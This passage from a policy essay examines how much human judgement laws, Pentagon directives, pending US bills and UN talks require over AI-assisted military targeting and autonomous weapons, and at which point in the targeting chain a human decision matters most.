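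Asaro defends a similar position, as well as the legal argument. Kahn (2022) calls this position "Prohibitionism" and quotes him as saying that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life". The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), in a survey of such claims, notes that Human Rights Watch has also appealed to dignity. In August 2026 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, jointly appealed for a treaty. *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reports that they called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line" that the world was close to crossing.

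The most prominent recent statement of the argument comes from the Catholic Church. Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), released by the Vatican on 25 May, discusses war as part of a longer treatment of AI. Its main inference, quoted in the US Catholic bishops' summary, *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (USCCB, 2026), is that nobody may entrust lethal decisions to artificial systems, because moral judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and "the recognition of the other as a person". Cusimano Love's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026) lists the encyclical's demands of governments and armies: people must be able to trace every use of force to a human decision, force must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", and states must agree on a shared framework to curb the arms race.

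The main difficulty is that much ordinary warfare fails the same test. Sharkey (2018) observes that other weapons also compromise dignity and that the concept is ambiguous, and recommends combining the dignity objection with other objections to autonomous weapons. Gunners who shell a trench don't consider each soldier in it. When AFATDS sent a radar detection straight to the guns in 2001, nobody thought about the particular crew being targeted. In Davidovic's comparison, one operator picks out a man because he is in enemy territory, wears the enemy's uniform, carries a rocket launcher and is approaching a friendly base. Another operator tells a defence system to engage anyone who meets the same description. Davidovic sees no significant moral difference if the information is equally good.

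A defender can accept part of this and say that blind shelling is also troubling, which would make the argument a criticism of much existing practice. Davidovic's comparison also leaves out that the first operator can still change their mind if the man stumbles, drops the launcher or turns out to be fifteen. The second operator has given up that chance, however good the description was.

DiNapoli illustrates that chance with a hypothetical case. An armed, autonomous Reaper drone follows a group of enemy fighters through a crowded city. It holds fire until they turn into a quieter street, then kills them along with several civilians. DiNapoli assumes that the strike is lawful, because the civilian deaths were not excessive and the drone had waited for a less crowded place. But a human might have waited one more block, where the fighters would have reached a clearing with no civilians.

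The example is less decisive than it seems. If waiting one more block was possible and had no drawback, the duty to take feasible precautions arguably already required it, and a programmer could write that rule. A nervous human crew might also have fired in the first street. DiNapoli makes a broader and more persuasive claim that people on one side of a war need to recognise the humanity of those on the other, and that distance makes this harder. DiNapoli cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people were less willing to give someone electric shocks when the victim was close by. But this also counts against some human approvals, such as when an officer in another country approves a target shown as a dot on a screen.

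*Crimes of Dispassion* extends the argument to the people who do the killing. It describes autonomous violence as dehumanising them as well as their victims, because authorisation and routine wear down moral restraint. That is partly a claim about psychology, which researchers could test. But no experiment could settle the claim that an unconsidered death wrongs the victim, and people who don't already share that intuition may find little in the argument to change their minds.

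### The same aim without approval of every attack

Some critics of "the human in the loop" share its supporters' goals. Davidovic also wants to prevent civilian deaths, and fears that "pretend human control" will distract from better ways to do so. Those might include better design and testing, or refusing to use AI at all for some purposes, such as killer robots with facial recognition. Albert (2026), in *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI*, accepts the pope's concern for dignity but thinks democracies must be ready to use AI in war, with much stronger guardrails, to protect that dignity.

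DiNapoli offers the most developed alternative, arguing that the US Defense Department should stop talking about loops, because a person can be in the loop while half asleep. It should instead adopt meaningful human control for all of targeting, including software that only nominates targets. DiNapoli defines control as generally meaningful if a person can understand and shape a system's outcomes. People can exercise it as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors, and less control in one role requires more in another. DiNapoli compares this to a father who walks to a busy road with his own child and a neighbour's. After years of teaching his own child, he trusts that child to stop when told, but he keeps a hand ready for the neighbour's.

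The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Asaro co-founded, proposed a much stricter definition in 2014. It requires full awareness of the target area, active thought about the attack with enough time to deliberate, and a quick way to call it off. DiNapoli rejects a general requirement that people be able to intervene, partly because many states already use defensive systems that don't allow it.

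The looser standard suits C-RAM but fits badly with DiNapoli's own reason for wanting people involved. An engineer who tests a drone in 2026 can't recognise the humanity of someone it encounters in a street in 2028. Supervision has a similar limit. DiNapoli likens the supervisor of a drone swarm to a person making popcorn, who can't control each kernel but can stop the microwave when the popcorn starts to burn. But the supervisor of a swarm may not see that something is wrong until the swarm has killed a family.

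### What would satisfy each argument

Suppose careful trials showed that a machine made half as many wrongful attacks as the best human crews in the conditions where an army planned to use it. The three arguments would then lead to different policies.

| Argument | What the person is there to do | If the machine makes fewer mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Weigh civilian harm against military advantage on reasonably current facts | The person might decide for more attacks at once, but would still have to decide |
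| Error | Catch what the software misses | The person can go, unless review still improves the results |
| Dignity | Consider the deaths of the people under attack | The person has to stay |

The arguments also lead to different intervention points. Lowrance and colleagues proposed a controller that orders fewer checks when the software is more confident. This makes sense if the checks are meant to catch errors, but not if they are meant to respect dignity, because a correctly identified soldier is also a person whose death someone should consider. Under the dignity argument, the people the software identifies correctly may matter most. The preprint *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* similarly notes that some arguments from moral duty support especially strict human control.

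In its 2026 recommendations, Human Rights Watch, with the campaign Stop Killer Robots, calls for an immediate moratorium on armies basing targeting decisions on any kind of AI, including generative AI. This goes further than requiring human approval, because it also covers decision-support systems, where a person already approves the attack. Human Rights Watch also wants states to disclose immediately what role AI plays in their use of force.

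The moratorium would last until states stopped using unreliable data and data gathered in breach of human rights, and made the systems predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. States would also have to keep the speed and scale of operations within what users can mentally handle, so that life-and-death decisions don't become automatic in practice. These conditions mostly address the legal and error arguments, and an army could in principle meet them. Human Rights Watch separately wants a treaty with both prohibitions and regulations for weapons that select and engage targets by themselves.

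## What do laws, military rules and pending bills require?

Existing law is much looser than anything Human Rights Watch proposes. CNN reported that it makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the kill chain an armed force may use AI. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." That would be true whether an officer studies the video before approving one strike or approves a week's settings for AFATDS. A force's own policies mostly determine which kind of approval it must have, and legislators in Washington have proposed several bills to tighten them.

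### What Directive 3000.09 requires of a weapon

The main American policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. Those who authorise or operate the weapons have a separate duty to do so with "appropriate care" and within the law of war and the rules of engagement.

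Neither passage specifies how much judgement is enough or when someone must exercise it. The US government explained in 2018 that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. A person may exercise this judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without controlling it manually.

This flexibility is useful because a rule strict enough for a drone that hunts people would stop C-RAM from firing in time. But the flexibility also makes a breach hard to prove. If a munition searches a district for six hours and its commander never sees the launcher it hits, the Pentagon can say this was the appropriate level of human judgment for that munition, and the directive provides no measure that would show otherwise.

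The Department of Defense also sets more exact requirements. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from an operator, which amounts to an intervention point inside the weapon. The operator's display must show clearly which actions are the operator's and which are the system's. Realistic testing must also reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". The directive distinguishes these from the lowest possible risk, because a weapon could achieve that by never firing.

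The definitions determine which weapons get the closest scrutiny. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, but a whole type of target, such as every tank of a certain model, does not count as such a group. A munition is therefore semi-autonomous when an operator sends it against two launchers that a drone has just filmed, but autonomous when it is set to attack any launcher in the district.

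### Who approves the weapon

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it goes to units. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Before development, they check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they check that the controls, training and doctrine have been shown to let people exercise the judgement the directive calls for. If the algorithms or intended targets change substantially, the weapon must go through both approvals again.

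This review may be demanding, but it takes place long before any particular strike. The officials approve a kind of weapon and a way of using it, so they cannot know about a particular target, such as a lorry parked in an orchard three years later.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no autonomous mode. Supervised systems are also exempt if they defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks and engage only objects, not people. C-RAM fits that description. Michael Horowitz co-wrote the 2015 paper on meaningful human control and by 2023 ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that he called that year's revision "not a major policy change" and said it prohibited no particular weapon. The revision did add an exemption for supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles against equipment. The drone analyst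 Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made an armed robot dog easier to develop.

The deputy secretary of defence may also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Congress has not set its own standard for human judgement in these weapons, but its laws require the Pentagon to report waivers and changes to the directive. The Pentagon must also report its approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons each year until 2029.

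Outsiders know little about how strict the review is in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through it, and that an official asked about this in January 2023 would not discuss individual systems. The United States may have built nothing that needed the review, or programmes may have kept within the exemptions, but the public record doesn't show which.

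### The software that only proposes a target

The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, or to unguided munitions. In the case of the farmer's lorry, the program that labels the lorry a launcher is not a weapon, so nobody has to submit it for senior review, regardless of its error rate. The howitzer fires unguided shells, which are also excluded. If engineers put the same program into a munition that attacked whatever it recognised, the three officials would have to approve that munition twice.

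The program is still subject to other rules. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles require staff to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to be able to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. The law of war also governs the strike. None of these rules specifies how long the analyst must look at the video, or whether the analyst needs any evidence besides the program's label.

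### The unpublished doctrine of April 2026

Targeting doctrine covers the whole chain, including the software that proposes targets. The Pentagon approved a revised version in April 2026 but did not publish it. Katrina Manson reported on its contents for Bloomberg on 25 June, and Amoussou (2026) summarises her report in French in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. Under existing procedures a human operator initiates each action, while the new text envisages AI starting some steps under human supervision. Wondrasek (2026) quotes the central phrase, "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*

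The meaning of the quoted phrase depends on what counts as an action. If software notices a long vehicle in the orchard and turns a second drone towards it while an analyst watches, it has initiated an action, but nobody is in danger yet. If it sends a fire order that an officer has ten seconds to cancel, the officer is on the loop for the strike itself. The phrase covers both cases, so Wondrasek's conclusion that people will now monitor strikes and no longer initiate them goes further than the wording supports.

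A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders keep control of every engagement. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing current tools and the doctrine covers future ones. Under the directive, a weapon that could select a target and fire while a person merely watched would still be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and it would need senior approval unless it had an exemption or a waiver.

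According to Wondrasek, the doctrine warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas", but provides no ethical guidelines on them. Since only the 2018 edition is public, outside lawyers cannot check which steps the new edition leaves to a person, or whether a staff followed it.

### An order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. It does not specify what level of human judgement the new version must require. The update must respect the chain of command and "operational authorities", and fit a general policy of adopting AI faster and removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

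The same policy requires AI systems to be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A human on the loop would meet that definition, and an officer who reads the damage assessment and has the software corrected before the next strike arguably would too. The memorandum also has a section on accountability, but the obligations it lists for commanders concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' privacy. It mentions foreign civilians only indirectly, by listing reduced harm to civilians among AI's benefits.

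Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week later. In the letter, which Senator Gallego's office (2026) released, he doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. His question explicitly covered targeting recommendations from decision-support systems, which the existing directive leaves out. He also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country to get that ally to restrict American use of its bases or airspace.

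The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security discussed it. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new text had appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 version is still the one to consult. The Pentagon may have finished an update without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

### The bills in Congress

The Pentagon can revise a directive by itself, but not a statute. In Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026), Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, gave this as a reason for legislation, saying that directives can be "reinterpreted, waived or quietly revised". The most likely route into law is the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as must-pass.

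In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included a long set of rules on AI and autonomous weapons in its draft. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) traces most of the text to the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and substantial parts to a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. News reports often call the text Kelly's amendment. The rules would write into law the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" and its review process, and would require systems to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

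The draft turns these phrases into features an inspector could check for. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, interrupt it and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. After a strike on the farmer's lorry, an investigator could then learn that the program had scored it at 98 per cent for "launcher", but might not learn whether the analyst had looked at anything else. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses, and its operational test office would check that weapons worked as expected. Liang points out that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

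Small Wars Journal probably overstated the amendment's effect when it reported that it would stop the Pentagon from eliminating people from the kill chain, since a commander can be responsible for everything a weapon does without having chosen any of its targets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the defence bill would also forbid using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, again without detailing what that would involve. Tsotniashvili supported the provision but feared that it might preserve only "the appearance of human control". Just Security similarly objects that automation bias can weaken control that exists on paper.

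The draft contains one clear prohibition, on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI.

Senator Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, or HALO Act, is stricter about who is responsible. According to The Debrief's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the bill would require the Pentagon to designate an accountable commander for any engagement with an AI-enabled autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. That commander would keep "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". A weapon would have to stay within a set area, period and list of targets. If it could not finish the attack within those limits, it would have to stop until both an operator and a commander had reviewed the situation. The rules would also apply to weapons already in service, and the Pentagon might have to modify, suspend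 or retire some of them. Certain defensive systems would be exempt.

In July, Republican Tom Barrett and Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs introduced a shorter bill in the House. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* quotes its main requirement, that intentionally lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons be subject to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because of the "or", oversight alone could be enough, and that might mean a person on the loop. An officer who watches a countdown and does nothing could arguably satisfy the wording, even though Beyer said that no machine should be able to kill someone by its own decision.

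For the first five years, the bill would also require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, which is the more original of its two main requirements. This directly addresses the mistake about the lorry, since a scout with binoculars might see the irrigation pipe. It would help less if a second look at the same blurred video counted as a separate source.

Of these measures, the House Armed Services Committee's version of the defence bill covers the earliest stages of planning a strike. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would direct the Pentagon to write or revise guidance for AI that may "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. This includes software for planning operations, developing targets, matching weapons to them and recommending attacks.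 Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called it a "big change", and argued that the many specialists on a conventional planning staff check one another, whereas the reasoning of an AI system that does their work is almost impossible to follow. The provision would let the Pentagon decide what the guidance says, so the resulting rules could be strict or vague.

The table applies these rules to the orchard case, in which a program labels the lorry a launcher, an officer approves the strike and a howitzer fires unguided shells. The last column is an interpretation of the reported wording.

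| Rule | Step | Standard for people | Effect on the orchard strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, in force | Design, approval and use of weapons | Appropriate levels of judgement | None; it excludes both the program and the shells |
| April 2026 doctrine, approved | The whole targeting chain | Monitoring of actions that AI initiates | Applies, but which steps need approval is unclear |
| Senate committee's defence bill | Weapons and other military AI | Appropriate judgement and ultimate responsibility | Probably requires records and some human judgement |
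| HALO Act | Identifying, recommending, ranking and engaging targets | A designated commander keeps control | Design rules probably reach the program; the commander rule may not reach a howitzer |
| July House bill | Lethal use, and checking AI-generated targets | Oversight, approval or a human in the loop | Someone must verify the "launcher" without AI |
| House committee's defence bill | Planning through to engagement recommendations | For the Pentagon to write | The Pentagon must issue guidance on such programs |

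The House and Senate must agree on one text, and they can drop or rewrite any provision in the two committees' drafts before they do. The House Armed Services Committee released the final version, which was still a bill, on 8 December 2026, according to Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*.

### Allied formulas and the UN talks

America's allies use equally short formulas, several of which are collected by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. Britain's November 2024 rules for military AI require "appropriate human oversight", while a broader British policy refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. The Cove describes Australia's position at the UN as permissive in form and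 aligned with AUKUS, its defence pact with Britain and the United States.

These formulas differ more in their nouns than in their adjectives. Oversight can mean only watching a system, while a person can be responsible for a system without watching it. Control implies that the person can change what happens. None of the formulas specifies the step in the targeting chain to which it applies, so a British officer and an American officer who approved the same target from the same screen could each claim to have met their own country's standard.

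The Cove reports that 42 states advocated meaningful human control in a joint statement to the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons in September 2025, and that Australia was not among them. *Human Responsibility Retained*, published by the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy, counts more than 70 states in favour of a binding standard at the group's session of 2 to 6 March 2026. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the later one includes states that preferred the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

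A central dispute in the talks is whether existing humanitarian law is enough or states need new rules. The group works by consensus, so a large majority cannot adopt a treaty over the objections of a few military powers. More than a decade of talks had produced no binding treaty by early September 2026, as Wondrasek noted. The United States has promoted a voluntary declaration on military AI since 2023, and nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024. Any treaty from this group would deal with autonomous weapons and might not cover the program that labels the lorry.

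### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to limit how an armed force uses its software. Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude, had safeguards against the use of its software for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards, and in February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions". It designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products it considers a danger to national security.

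The Pentagon held that it should be able to use the models for anything the law allows, without further restrictions from a company. NSPM-11 later made a similar principle government policy. Under the memorandum, no company may be able to disable a military AI system, prevent its use or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. Any waiver can last at most a year. The military concern is real, since a unit that relies on a model in battle cannot have its supplier switch it off.

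Anthropic wanted specific commitments written into the contract, where the Pentagon could not have changed them alone. OpenAI, a rival developer, reached an agreement that refers to the Pentagon's existing policy requirements for human control, according to the Lieber Institute. The protection this gives depends partly on whether the agreement's requirements change when the Pentagon rewrites those policies. Even Anthropic's limits would have left a large gap, because a ban on fully autonomous weapons still lets a model propose targets for an officer to approve.

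The courts have divided over the designation. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November. Both cases are about how the government may treat a supplier, and neither settles how much human judgement a strike requires.

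## At which point in the chain does a human decision matter most?

Most rules that call for human judgement don't specify at which step someone must exercise it. People can decide at four main points: when they set the rules and the area for attacks, when they build the target list, when they approve a single attack, and after launch, while they can still stop it.

Suppose an enemy brigade has its headquarters in an office building, and analysts put the building on the target list on 1 March. The brigade leaves on 10 April, and a medical charity opens a clinic on the ground floor on 20 April. An aircraft is due to bomb the building on 2 May. The structure and its coordinates have not changed since March, but the building is now a protected medical facility instead of a lawful target. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes a similar case, in which fighters use a hospital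 as a command centre but may have moved on a week later, when local people have begun to return.

### Setting the rules and the area

The commander who sets the rules decides what kinds of target a force may attack, where and for how long. For example, a rule might allow attacks on brigade headquarters anywhere in a district until the end of May. The commander can know the law, how the enemy is organised and roughly where civilians live, and can still change almost everything, including the weapons and how certain an identification must be. But the commander can't know what will be inside a particular building in two months. Without a later human decision, nobody will catch a mistake about an individual target.

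*Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes making these early decisions more formal through "advance control directives", which people would draw up before deploying an autonomous system so that someone is responsible for what it does.

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that the legal duty to verify a target applies to the specific person or object under attack, not to a type of target. Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that fits those findings. If a weapon searches for its own targets, nobody can finish the last task before launch, because there is no particular target yet.

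The ICRC instead holds that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful, so they must do so when they activate the weapon, for every strike it might carry out throughout the area and period of its use. Sari replies that nobody can verify an unknown object in advance, so the ICRC's premise would make every such weapon unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim. Sari would let a machine do part of the verification if it can meet the legal standard, but would still require people to do it where that is feasible and more reliable.

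Sari's reply is logically convincing, but it doesn't undermine the ICRC's practical advice to restrict the types of target, the area and the duration. A weapon that searches an empty valley for an hour will encounter fewer unexpected situations than one that searches a district for a month.

Proportionality raises the same problem, and Sari sees three ways to deal with it. The weapon can send its data back to a person, which takes time. Software can assess proportionality, though Sari thinks current systems aren't sophisticated enough. Or the weapon can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which makes it much less useful. Breaking off would protect the clinic only if the weapon could detect the patients behind the walls.

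Rules set in advance work best when the weapon can detect what makes the target military. The Harpy drone compares radar emissions with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems, and aborts if the radar switches off before impact. A headquarters emits no equivalent signal, so a camera-guided weapon would recognise the building by its shape, which would be the same on 2 May as on 1 March even if the building were no longer a headquarters.

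Software that looks for headquarters would have to rely on what Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, calls proxy features. These are signs that often accompany a lawful target but don't make it lawful, such as aerials on the roof and guards at the door. In one of Wolf's examples, an object that shows every sign is a real target 99 per cent of the time, but only half of the real targets show every sign. If the commander accepts objects that show 90 per cent of the signs, the software will find more real targets but also flag more civilians. Whoever sets the rules makes this trade-off, and the officer who later approves a strike may not know about it.

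### Building the target list

Ekelhof, who took part in targeting courses and wargames and spoke to more than fifty military practitioners, concludes that the debate about autonomous weapons focuses too much on the moment a weapon is used. In NATO's targeting process, the steps from "find" to "assess" fall mostly in the fifth of six phases, after the commander has set objectives and approved a list of targets.

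Analysts may spend many months studying how an enemy system fits together before they propose targets, and staff then check the intelligence behind each one. A Pentagon intelligence specialist told Ekelhof that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting.

The people who put the headquarters on the target list can therefore know a great deal about it, and they usually have more time than anyone later in the chain. They can ask for more evidence, restrict how the force may attack the building, or leave it off the list. Ekelhof argues that people exert control throughout this process and that a decision at one step almost always limits the choices at the next. So a program that selects which images an analyst sees can affect the choice of targets as much as software inside a weapon can.

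The analysts on 1 March can't catch anything that happens afterwards. As Sari points out, staff validate a target as it appears in a file, sometimes weeks before the attack. The British military manual tells forces to review target lists constantly, and gives the example of a headquarters that stops being a lawful target when the unit moves elsewhere. The Danish and Norwegian manuals also make clear that being on an approved list isn't enough to justify an attack. The decision to list the target on 1 March was sound, but someone had to decide again after the brigade left.

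Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers every stage at which a mistake could lead to an attack on civilians. These include deciding which classes of target are lawful, choosing the method and features for recognising them, applying these to individual cases, and finding the target. If the duty stopped at legal status, an army could study a factory carefully and then bomb a similar one next door. During the Kosovo war, NATO hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for a different building, an error that checking the address would have prevented. In the clinic example, the aircrew would find the right building, but its status would have changed, so checking the address would not prevent the mistake.

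The law requires only "feasible" precautions, and Wolf reads this as allowing armies to weigh the civilian lives a check might save against the military disadvantage of making it. It would be hard to justify skipping another drone flight over a building that can't move, because waiting for the flight carries little military risk. If the target is a launcher about to fire, the same delay might be too risky.

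### Options the commander never sees

Ekelhof's point about links that limit later ones has become more urgent as software searches more of the data. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes a trap in which software determines which options reach the commander, and the screen shows one target without the alternatives. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, in which the alternatives remain visible.

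Suppose the software ranks a former headquarters, now a clinic, as the top target because its file is complete and its coordinates are exact. A recent video of people queuing outside gets a low score because the program was trained to detect military vehicles. The officer sees a validated target and a suitable bomb. Telling the officer to be more sceptical may not help much, because nothing on the screen suggests that the building is a clinic.

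Talbert's evidence is mostly anecdotal. In one exercise, an AI system monitoring hotel cameras lost a man who had lowered his head and put on a simple disguise. The system gave that camera's footage a low priority and promoted stronger matches from elsewhere. After another sensor suggested that the man had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk. The analyst could do this because the footage was still available and the other sensor had prompted a second look.

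Commanders have always depended on staff who filter information, and human filtering can hide options just as AI can. But a commander can ask an intelligence officer what else was in the reports, and may have no practical way to get that answer from a ranking program. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to specify when software must show alternative targets, competing explanations or its own uncertainty.

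Talbert also proposes that, where there are enough people, one person should find a target and another authorise the attack. Analysts would record a first judgement before seeing the software's confidence score, and the person authorising a strike would give a one-sentence reason for it. Questioning a target should be as easy as approving it, instead of taking five clicks when approval takes one. Talbert accepts that some of these measures would be impractical in missile defence and that people under pressure will find ways around them. The measures would also do little for the clinic if the video of the queue stayed hidden, so the rule about what the software must show seems the most important.

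### Approving the single attack

On the morning of 2 May, the approving officer can know things that the analysts could not have known in March. A drone can show who is entering the building, and someone can check whether any aid group has reported a new clinic. The officer can still refuse, wait, or order another look. But when approving the strike, the officer can't account for changes that happen while the weapon is in flight, or for evidence they never received.

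NATO's procedure includes a final check called positive identification, which is supposed to give reasonable certainty that the object is a valid military target. Sari considers verification complete at this point, but also cites Ekelhof's later observation that staff can sometimes meet the formal standard with a single intelligence source that doesn't establish the object's legal status. An aircrew can match the roof and coordinates to the correct building without learning about the clinic.

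*What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini's 2019 report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argues for requiring a decision this late. It criticises the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach as "overly permissive". Under that approach, commanders exercise meaningful human control when they plan an attack. Planning can cover a fixed target that the staff already know about, but it is of little use for targets that turn up during the operation. If a weapon then acts alone among civilians, the state still owes those civilians care but no longer has anyone who can influence what happens.

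Amoroso and Tamburrini cite Ekelhof in connection with the Dutch policy, but Ekelhof describes control spread over the whole process, including the late stages, and does not argue that control at the planning stage is enough. Their disagreement is about emphasis. Ekelhof worries that people overlook the early decisions, while Amoroso and Tamburrini worry that governments will use those decisions to excuse the absence of later ones.

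Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject a single rule for all weapons. They adapt a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the first level, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, software suggests several targets and a person chooses one. At the third, software selects a target and a person must approve it. The fourth and fifth levels correspond to a human on the loop and out of the loop.

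The first two levels would be the default, and states would have to agree on any exceptions. Defences against incoming rockets could use the fourth level, but the fifth would never count as meaningful control. The third would be acceptable for targets planned in advance because people have already made the main decision. The person approving the attack would then have to confirm that nothing had changed that might make it unlawful, which is the check needed in the clinic case.

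The triage trap shows a weakness in the scale. A program that offers three targets is at the second level, but if it leaves out the best reasons to reject all three, the officer may have less real choice than someone at the third level who sees a single target and all the evidence. The levels describe who acts, so an army would also need a rule about what that person gets to see.

### Stopping the attack after launch

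The operator of a guided weapon may have the most recent view of the target of anyone in the chain. If people carry a stretcher out of the building while the weapon is in flight, the operator may be able to steer it away. But there is no time to interview a witness or reread the file, and a camera that shows only the roof can't show what the rooms below are used for. Some weapons, such as ordinary artillery shells, can't be diverted once fired.

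A late veto also depends on a radio link, which jamming often breaks in Ukraine. The pilot of a small attack drone watches its video and sends steering commands back. A jammer drowns these signals in noise, and one near the target becomes more effective as the drone flies toward it and away from the pilot. Some drones can complete the attack without the link. The pilot marks the target while the video still works, and onboard software then keeps the drone pointed at it. According to Michael Carey's Lieber Institute post *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), the human part often ends at this "lock-on", hundreds of metres from impact. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would take 20 seconds to cover the last 400 metres, and without the link nobody could call it off in that time.

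If the link fails before the target comes into view, the pilot has nothing to lock on to. The force can then give up the attack or launch a drone that searches for a type of target by itself. If it launches the drone, the last human decision is made at launch and covers only a target description and an area. Jamming therefore first removes the chance to stop an attack and then, for targets farther away, the chance to approve the specific target.

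Carey, who heads an advocacy group called the American Society for AI, goes too far in declaring the requirement for human approval of every lethal attack "effectively dead". A pilot who locks on to a vehicle has still chosen that vehicle, and Carey acknowledges that drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable cannot be jammed. Carey is more persuasive about the limits of approval in heavy fighting, saying that approving a machine's targets within seconds often amounts to "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". Ukraine's drone commander describes a zone about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front where drones make movement close to suicidal, and operators report more attacks than they can properly review.

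### A map instead of a signature

Carey would replace approval of each attack with two earlier decisions. The commander would first choose the weapon's program, which sets its permitted targets, rules and degree of autonomy. Aegis commanders already do something similar. The commander would also divide the battlefield into cells, each with a risk rating, a limit on autonomy and an expiry time. The drone would change its behaviour when it crossed a boundary or a time limit passed, even without a radio link.

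In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a drone that had passed tests for a certain type of target could attack by itself. Near a hospital, only a drone with a higher rating could do so, and others would need direct human control. When a cell's time ran out, the drone would return to its most restrictive mode until someone loaded a new instruction. Navigation drifts when jamming blocks satellite signals, so a drone whose position estimate was too uncertain for a given cell would not qualify to operate there autonomously.

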